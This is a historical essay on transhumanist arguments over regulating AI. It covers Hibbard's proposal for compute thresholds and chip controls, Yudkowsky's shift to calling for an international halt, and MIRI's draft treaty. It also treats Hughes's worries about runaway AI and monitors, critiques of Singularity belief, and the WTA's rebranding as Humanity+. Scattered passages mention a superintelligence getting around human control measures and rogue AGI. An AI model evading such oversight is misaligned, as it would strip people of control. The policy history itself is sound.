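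In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. Hibbard noted that chip factories, unlike chips, are not everywhere, so the state could control powerful chips where they are made. Chips above a thousandth of *N*, about 10¹² operations per second, would go only to inspected computing centres. Manufacturers could also build in a mechanism to shut down large clusters running without a certificate. Police would recruit informers, and an international body like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, would oversee treaties. In the milder version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and convinced them that the design complied.

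The hardware half of the proposal answers the challenge well. Officials can count chips and inspect buildings, and the rule would have affected almost nobody at first. Hibbard's example of the kind of facility where AI would appear ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, one twenty-fifth of the limit. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, such facilities would reach the limit in about seven years.

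The limit itself is harder to justify. The FAQ estimates the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, so a machine just under the limit might have anywhere from a hundredth of a brain's power to ten times as much. Hibbard himself raised a worse case, in which the AI project Novamente reaches human-level intelligence with 10¹¹ operations per second. A single chip that anyone could buy would then be enough.

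The half of Hibbard's draft law about values fails because an inspector could not rule out the kind of failure that Yudkowsky later illustrated with smileys. In 2003, Yudkowsky's examples were a drug and "quintillions" of tiny mannequins, either of which would satisfy Hibbard's rule. If Congress had passed the draft, the law would have required builders to use a method that Hibbard himself replaced a year later, in 2004. Yudkowsky had predicted something close to this in 2001, when he warned against giving any one theory official status. The licensing scheme doesn't need the values clause and would have been stronger without it.

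Yudkowsky remarked that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would ban Hibbard's architecture, which he called "invariably fatal". Hibbard answered that banning reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence. A better reply would have been that Yudkowsky had just named a regulation that nearly met his own challenge. If the architecture was invariably fatal, banning it would improve the odds, and the only thing missing was a way to enforce the ban.

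By then the argument was also about democracy. Samantha Atkins, another SL4 member, had written that most Americans believe in demons and cannot find Iraq on a map. Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard on 29 May that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the institute.

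### If the institute got there first

Hibbard also criticized Yudkowsky's 2004 plan, collective volition. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he acknowledged that the plan no longer relied on undefined words such as "good", but objected that it still did not address politics before the Singularity. He therefore inferred that the Singularity Institute really planned to build AI before anyone else.

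Hibbard thought this very unlikely with Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense as competitors. Even if it happened, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited the case of George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who filed a patent application for an encryption device in 1977 and, in Hibbard's account, was threatened with prison. Hibbard added that the government had since more or less given up suppressing cryptography, so the case also shows that government attempts at secrecy can fail.

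His best objection was that if the machine, working as designed, found no reliable common wish and stopped, nothing would prevent another group from creating a superintelligence by another method. If the institute then turned to politics, he expected it to lose, because voters would already be enjoying the benefits of smarter machines. This is a serious problem that better programming would not solve.

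Hibbard also doubted that the institute could prove mathematically, as it hoped to, that a machine's goal would never change, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that some truths can't be proved within a given consistent system. The theorem lends his doubt little support, since it gives no reason to think that this particular statement is unprovable.

### The Stanford Summit and wta-talk

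In April 2006 the Singularity Institute and Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program announced a public conference on superintelligence for 13 May. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to the Extropians in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Three days before the event, Hibbard (2006) complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines.

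Hibbard went through the programme. The environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted a total ban. The inventor Ray Kurzweil supported regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology but seemed pessimistic about AI. Bostrom had been very clear about existential threats, but Hibbard knew of nothing Bostrom had written in favour of regulating intelligent machines. The FAQ's demand that builders justify launching a superintelligence comes close to supporting such regulation. Hibbard thought James Hughes was the obvious person to invite.

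Hughes's reply to the thread about Hibbard's complaint survives in the Extropians' archive, with wta-talk's tag in the subject line. He strongly agreed that people discussing superintelligence had paid too little attention to regulation, and he suggested the law professor Gary Marchant as another possible speaker. His reason was that calls for complete prohibition were coming, and transhumanists could keep the technology legal by first proposing moderate rules against hostile uses of AI and "runaway AI".

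Hibbard wanted regulation because he expected disaster without it. Hughes wanted similar laws, but at least in this message, he also wanted them to protect progress. His tactic works if moderate rules reassure people, but they might alarm them instead, since a government that licenses something as dangerous tells the public it is dangerous. Hughes did not discuss this in his short message.

A reader suggested that Hibbard send questions to the Summit, and he did so the same day. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he asked whether the institute intended to build AI first and have it take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone would enforce Yudkowsky's design except through government. The institute had said in 2001 that its strategy included a third possibility, persuading other projects to adopt the design. But Hibbard's question was fair, because Yudkowsky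 had admitted in 2003 that he saw little or no hope for people who were only "casually agreeable".

In *two questions for Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard responded to Kurzweil's claim that a greater intelligence will always get around the measures of a lesser one. He asked whether an AI that valued human happiness would have any motive to do so. His second question concerned Kurzweil's hope that AI would share our values because it would be part of our bodies and brains. Hibbard asked whether a few radically enhanced people who kept their competitive instincts might create a society that the vast majority would not want.

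At the next year's Summit, in San Francisco, one speaker did argue for regulation. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) spoke as a "technoprogressive", a left-leaning transhumanist who wants new technologies publicly regulated and their benefits widely shared. He proposed licences for dangerous machine abilities, modelled on driving licences, and suggested that perhaps only governments should own the most powerful systems. He pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which some forty countries restrict trade in supercomputers and cryptographic software. He also said that some technology might need to be banned, which goes well beyond the moderate rules of his 2006 message.

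Hughes was also worried about AI that nobody had deliberately built. His example was the Storm Worm, a network of up to two million infected computers that attacked researchers who tried to examine it. Hibbard's inspectors would not find such a network by visiting computing centres. Hughes wanted international monitoring instead, but he saw that the monitors would probably need powerful AI of their own. He compared them to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield.

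### Yudkowsky's call for a halt

Yudkowsky now wants governments to do far more than Hibbard asked. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes him as telling the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about "an effective international treaty shutting A.I. down", and that anything less would be a "sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

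The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has moved the same way. According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), it changed strategy in 2024 and now works to convince policymakers and the public that a global halt is needed. It has published an op-ed asking the US government to lead one. In 2003, Hibbard cited SL4's reaction to testimony before Congressman Brad Sherman's committee as a sign that Singularity enthusiasts would resist regulation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Sherman held up Yudkowsky's book in Congress in January 2026.

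This reverses Yudkowsky's 2001 position on "relinquishment", the policy of giving up a technology altogether. He called it implausible "to the point of impossibility", and said he would like to see the world give up nuclear weapons as a test case before anyone claimed to be able to halt the growth of computing power. He also argued that a ban would hand AI to the states and factions that ignored it, and that delay would make AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly.

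*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is meant to address those objections. It would mainly limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research, so that better methods do not undermine the limits. For countries that build superintelligence anyway, MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement lists sanctions and, if other measures fail, narrow cyber and military attacks on their facilities.

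Yudkowsky's view of the danger has changed much less. The book's title repeats the point he made to Hibbard in 2003, that it hardly matters who builds the machine if nobody knows how to build it safely. He still does not trust rules that let developers continue once they satisfy an inspector. A halt avoids the problem he raised in 2001, because officials need only find and stop large training projects, without having to recognise a friendly design.

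In 2003, Hibbard had already proposed much of what is in the agreement, including a computing threshold, chip controls and treaties. The agreement also shares a weakness with his proposal. In its published version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) say they believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI methods could make it less effective. They also concede that the political will does not yet exist. Yudkowsky raised the same problem with Bill Joy's proposal in 2001, objecting that the "we" who were supposed to give up AI did not exist.

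## Forecast or faith: the dispute over the Singularity and the change to Humanity+

Hibbard's plan for regulation allowed for decades before the first intelligent machines. Others expected them much sooner. At the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007, the AI developer Peter Voss told an audience of about 600 that AIs would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years", and quite likely in less than five.

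### Three schools and one date

Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported a talk at the same Summit in which Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the Singularity into three schools. The Event Horizon school follows Vinge, who thought we cannot foresee a world with minds greater than ours, just as an outside observer cannot see into a black hole. The Intelligence Explosion school follows Good's idea of a feedback loop in which smart systems design smarter ones. The Accelerationist school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, expects information technology to keep improving exponentially and a Singularity to occur before 2050.

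Only Kurzweil's Accelerationist school yields a date. Vinge's idea concerns how little we can know about the world after the Singularity. Good's describes what follows if a machine can improve its own intelligence, and leaves open when that will be. Yudkowsky pointed out that a mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds, but this describes speed after the Singularity and doesn't help to date it. He thought the three schools supported one another but that none required the others. Vinge's and Kurzweil's are hard to reconcile, though, because if nobody can foresee the world after the Singularity, Kurzweil has no basis for predicting that people will have merged with their machines.

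Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether progress was accelerating. He noted that world economic output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6% a year for a century, and that life expectancy was not accelerating either. Kurzweil replied that he was mostly talking about information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in quality. An Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a far more capable iMac cost $1,149.

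That answer is good for computers, but a date for AI also depends on assuming that cheap computing power soon leads to intelligence, and the price of an iMac is no evidence for that. Bostrom had been more careful in the FAQ, where he estimated a date for the hardware but gave none for the software. The machines Voss expected within ten years had not appeared by 2017. Kurzweil told the Summit that AIs would exist before 2030, so his deadline has not yet passed.

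### What members expected

The WTA surveyed its members in 2007 and released the results on 15 January 2008. The next day, Reynolds (2008) highlighted two of them in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, written for the Center for Genetics and Society, a critic of the movement. Almost a third of respondents predicted that "emerging technologies will cause an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Only 46% agreed that "humans and posthumans will be able to coexist in one society and polity". Reynolds did not say how many of the association's roughly 5,000 members responded, and those who did may have held stronger views about the future than those who didn't.

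The first result is a poor measure of belief in a Singularity. The question didn't mention AI, so a member who feared a war with nanotechnological weapons could have said yes. Believers in a Singularity could have said no if they expected it to be peaceful, since "cataclysmic" usually means disastrous, or if they expected a slow takeoff or thought it would come in 2045. The true share of believers could therefore be higher or lower than a third. Hughes later cited the survey for his claim that only a minority of transhumanists expected a Singularity by 2050. If he was relying on this question, he stretched its time frame by ten years.

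The figure shows that most respondents did not predict a sudden upheaval by 2040. This is useful because the FAQ cited no poll when it reported that many transhumanists expected superintelligence in the first third of the century.

Reynolds concluded that many members were happy to promote technologies they expected to have bad results, and that a majority foresaw serious conflict between enhanced people and everyone else. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the 46% figure, because some of the other 54% may have been undecided, and others may have expected posthumans to live peacefully somewhere else.

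### Carrico on "superlative" technology

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, had been making a more thorough criticism on his blog, Amor Mundi. He was on the left, cared a great deal about technology policy and had some transhumanist friends. In *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)*, Carrico (2007) used "superlative" to describe talk that dwells on an idealised distant future, gives technology a significance once found in religion, and invites people to identify with one future instead of debating it. He was not using the word to mean that a change would be large, since he expected large changes himself.

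He spread the argument over several posts in September and October 2007. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Theologians describe God as all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. In *A Superlative Schema* (2007), Carrico matched these attributes with superintelligence, superhuman capacities (especially very long life) and superabundance.
2. The appeal of the three "super" ideas therefore comes largely from religious hopes, and from a fear of human limits.
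3. People who build an identity around one future stop being able to discuss it, because they take disagreement as persecution. Carrico developed this point in *Superlative Church* (2007).
4. The means to end poverty already exist. The obstacles are political, such as greed and short-sightedness, and new technology will not remove them.
5. So talk of superintelligence distracts people from present politics and makes democratic decisions about real technologies worse.

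A sympathetic commenter gave an example of step 4. Some enthusiasts thought nanotechnology would let us pave the deserts with solar panels and use the power to turn seawater into drinking water. The commenter argued that people lack water mainly for political and economic reasons, and that the plan's supporters ignore its effects on the deserts and the sea. Another commenter replied that no law of nature prevents a political problem from having a technological solution. This is right, so step 4 is too strong as a general rule. For example, a cheap vaccine can save poor people's lives even if their government remains as greedy as before.

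Carrico's evidence for step 5 was uneven. He borrowed one example from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who blamed faith in future AI for word processors that "correct" things their users meant to write. But a programmer could add that feature without having any opinion about superintelligence. Carrico's nanotechnology example was stronger, because people were arguing over whether public money and regulation should be based on the modest or the spectacular sense of the word.

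Richard Jones, who directed a British project on controlling matter with software, supported Carrico's criticism. In *We will have the power of the gods*, Jones complained that such discussions skip a technology's near-term problems and go straight to its most radical projections. In a comment on Carrico's *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing* (2007), he reported that audiences at public events did not generally react well to this kind of rhetoric. He wanted to talk about what nanotechnology might do, but had to keep explaining that no fixed future was coming.

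### Is it false because it sounds religious?

Nick Tarleton gave the best reply, in the comments on Carrico's *Still More on Superlativity* (2007). He agreed that dismissing religious-sounding claims usually works well, and said he had once dismissed the Singularity for the same reason. But reality, he argued, is "under no obligation" to follow the rule. Whether a small group could build a powerful AI is largely a technical question, whatever the motives of the people asking it.

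Tarleton argued that if superintelligence had a real chance of arriving within a few decades, and would transform the world if it did, then it was a mistake that almost nobody was thinking about it. This argument did not promise anyone salvation. He added that someone could reasonably work on AI instead of politics, because politics already had plenty of people. In effect, he accepted Carrico's charge of distraction but argued that the distraction was worthwhile.

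Whether he was right depends on the probability of superintelligence, which Carrico declined to discuss. An anonymous commenter had already asked him why the Singularitarians' claims were false, rather than dangerous if false. When Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger, pressed him on molecular manufacturing, the building of products atom by atom, Carrico granted that it was logically possible and asked, "So what?" He also wrote that ridicule is an appropriate response to the ridiculous, and that Singularitarians often struck him as "just this side of batshit crazy".

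A regular commenter who signed as jimf supplied some of the missing argument. He pointed out that a nuclear bomb was an established technical possibility when Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, whereas nobody had shown that human-level AI was feasible. He recommended the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for technical criticism. Dreyfus denied that explicit rules could capture intelligence, which is a serious objection to programs built from rules and symbols but a much weaker one to systems that learn.

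Another commenter asked what might justify serious work on AI safety and listed some possible developments. One was a program that could find humanly understandable proofs of major open problems in mathematics. jimf agreed that such things would be "pretty interesting developments".

Anissimov's answers in *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing* mix hope and fear. He was looking for "Robot Gods and Utility Fogs" (a utility fog is a swarm of tiny machines that can take any shape), and thought one or both could exist by about 2030. He promised that reasonable transhumanists would abandon their pet projects if these proved untenable or broke the laws of physics, but he didn't say what, other than a law of physics, would persuade him that a project was untenable. He also told Jones that he was no longer very excited about molecular manufacturing, because the faster computers it produced would "massively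 increase the likelihood of rogue AGI" (artificial general intelligence outside human control). This fear suggests that he wasn't motivated only by a desire for a technological heaven.

jimf read the fear differently. In a comment on *A Superlative Schema*, he described three stages in the case for AI made by its most influential online advocate, and another commenter confirmed that he meant Yudkowsky. At first AI was the next step in evolution, whether or not humans survived. Then it was the rescuer of humanity, and every delay cost lives. Finally AI was itself the threat, and the task was to prove it friendly. jimf compared this with gurus who turn to prophecies of doom when their movements stop growing. The other commenter thought Yudkowsky's views had simply improved. The same history fits both readings, so it cannot settle whether the final argument about risk is sound.

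Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist with thirty years in computing, argued differently from Tarleton. He told Carrico that his expectations for the far future did not affect his opinions about health care or network security, because the timescales were so different. He called himself "reasonably confident" of certain outcomes and objected to words like "cult". He compared excluding transhumanists from politics to excluding gay people, though he acknowledged that the suffering was not comparable. Carrico took the comparison as proof of his point about identity.

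Prisco's reply protects him from the charge of distraction, but if superintelligence matters as much as Bostrom and Tarleton thought, it ought to affect what people do now.

That November Carrico answered Prisco's "Defense of Superlativity" on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Bostrom and Hughes had founded in 2005. Prisco had argued that nothing is supernatural, so our bodies and minds are machines, and a person is the information in a brain. He expected technology to copy that information into a computer by the end of this century or during the next. He did not expect to live that long, so he had signed up to have his body frozen. Carrico replied that a thing can be natural without being a machine, and that information always needs a physical carrier. Carrico was right that someone can reject the supernatural without accepting Prisco's view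 of the self.

Some transhumanists were comfortable with part of the comparison with religion. First Things' *Give Me That New Transhumanist Religion* quotes Prisco as writing that "our worldview can give a sense of meaning of life", as the great religions have done. Carrico had coined the list of superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance as an insult, but by August 2009, Carrico (2009) reported, Anissimov was calling it "a perfect summary of what we want and need".

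### Hughes on messiahs

Hughes made a related criticism in print. His chapter *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats* appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the volume edited by Bostrom and Ćirković that also contains Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. Millennialism is the expectation that a sudden transformation will soon bring in a new and better world. Hughes classed the Singularity Institute as a "messianic" form of it. He went over the argument again in 2012, and it can be set out in steps:

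1. Most Singularitarians think the technology will come whatever society does, and that governments are too slow and stupid to prevent a catastrophe.
2. That leaves only small groups of programmers, who must build the first superintelligence and make it friendly.
3. A few devoted people who bring a saviour into the world to defeat a great evil are following the pattern of messianic religion.
4. Relying on such a saviour is magical thinking.
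5. So the institute's project is a poor answer to the danger, and people should look to public policy.

Steps 1 and 2 fairly describe what Yudkowsky had told Hibbard in 2003. Step 3 points to a resemblance, and Tarleton's reply applies to it. Step 4 assumes that programmers cannot make a superintelligence friendly, but whether they can is again a technical question. The comparison also misses an important difference, because believers trust their messiah to be good, while Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would be deadly unless its makers solved a very hard problem.

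Hughes had a stronger point about policy. Even if Congress understood AI badly in 2003, that did not mean governments could never help, and people who assume they can't will not try to improve them. The institute has since turned to governments. Hughes disagreed with the institute mainly about what to do. He shared more of the forecast than the word "messianic" suggests, since he had warned the 2007 Summit about dangerous AI emerging from computer viruses.

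### From WTA to Humanity+

Meanwhile, the association was changing its board and name. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *2008 World Transhumanist Association Board Elections* (2008), eight candidates stood for five seats in January 2008, with voting from the 7th to the 13th. The Mormon association was an affiliate, and its voting members could also vote in the WTA.

Over the following months the board reviewed the WTA's public image and proposed that it trade as "Humanity Plus", with "h+" as its logo. In *WTA changes its image* (2008), a blog post of 18 July, a member who had voted in favour gave the result:

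| Vote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | 69.44% |
| No | 22 | 20.37% |
| Abstain | 11 | 10.19% |

Excluding abstentions, 77% voted for the change. Only 108 people took part, about 2% of the association's 5,000 members, though only paying members could vote. The blogger thought the change was meant to attract funding and support, and expected it to do little good or harm. The post does not mention the Singularity. One reader, who had been to a few transhumanist meetings in Toronto, wrote that the old name was confusing and "a little cultish", but that the people were not.

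The new name came into use gradually. Shanks's *H+ ≈ Humanity+ ≈ Humanity Plus ≈ WTA ≈ Extropy (etc.)* (2008) reported in October that the new website was still "coming soon", but *H+ Magazine* was already out. Its editor, RU Sirius, wrote in the first issue that when he told people he was working on a transhumanist webzine, nobody yet had any idea what he meant. In *I'm running for the Humanity+ Board* (2009), a candidate put the first issue's readership at 500,000 but gave no source. That would be about a hundred times the membership.

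These posts also show that the WTA rebranded itself in 2008, although Hughes's 2012 history of the movement gives the year as 2009. The members voted in July 2008, and by October the magazine listed Humanity+ as its publisher. The confusion is understandable because the legal name stayed the same, and the notice for the next election still called the organisation "Humanity+ (WTA)".

### Did Singularitarians take over the board?

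Hughes, a former secretary of the association and a leader of its defeated left wing, also claimed in 2012 that libertarians and Singularitarians launched a campaign in 2009 to take over the board and push out the left. He named Patri Friedman, a campaigner for floating city-states and the grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, as one of the allies they brought in. He said money from the investor Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's main backer, later helped them dominate the movement.

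The January 2009 election only weakly supports this. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) lists Sonia Arrison, George Dvorsky, Ben Goertzel, Todd Huffman and Mike LaTorra as the winners of the five two-year seats. Friedman won only a one-year seat, as did Jonas Lamis and Mike Treder. Four of the eight winners (Dvorsky, Goertzel, LaTorra and Treder) belonged to the IEET, Hughes's organisation. According to the notice *January 2009 Humanity+ (WTA) Board Elections*, candidates sent their statements to Hughes.

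The organisation did not look libertarian from outside either. That same month, Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009) complained that Humanity+ had become middle-of-the-road and focused too much on policy and government. The blogger preferred "suitably outrageous extremes".

The larger change came a year later, when the IEET announced on 8 January 2010 that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were stepping down from the board and that Goertzel would chair it. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010) lists the ten people then standing for election, including Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute; Natasha Vita-More, a former president of the Extropy Institute; and Kristi Scott, an IEET intern.

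Hughes was right that the left lost much of its presence on the board, but the lists do not show that anyone pushed it out. Voters had not removed the four who left. Dvorsky gave up a two-year seat after one year, which might suggest a quarrel, but the IEET gave no reason, and its friendly announcement would be unlikely to mention one. Goertzel is also hard to place in either camp, because he was both a builder of AI and one of the IEET's own people. One reader of the announcement called it a formal "divorce" between the two organisations and hoped that Humanity+ would now concentrate on "radical and visionary futurism". Another thanked Hughes for putting up with "all those rightists over the years".
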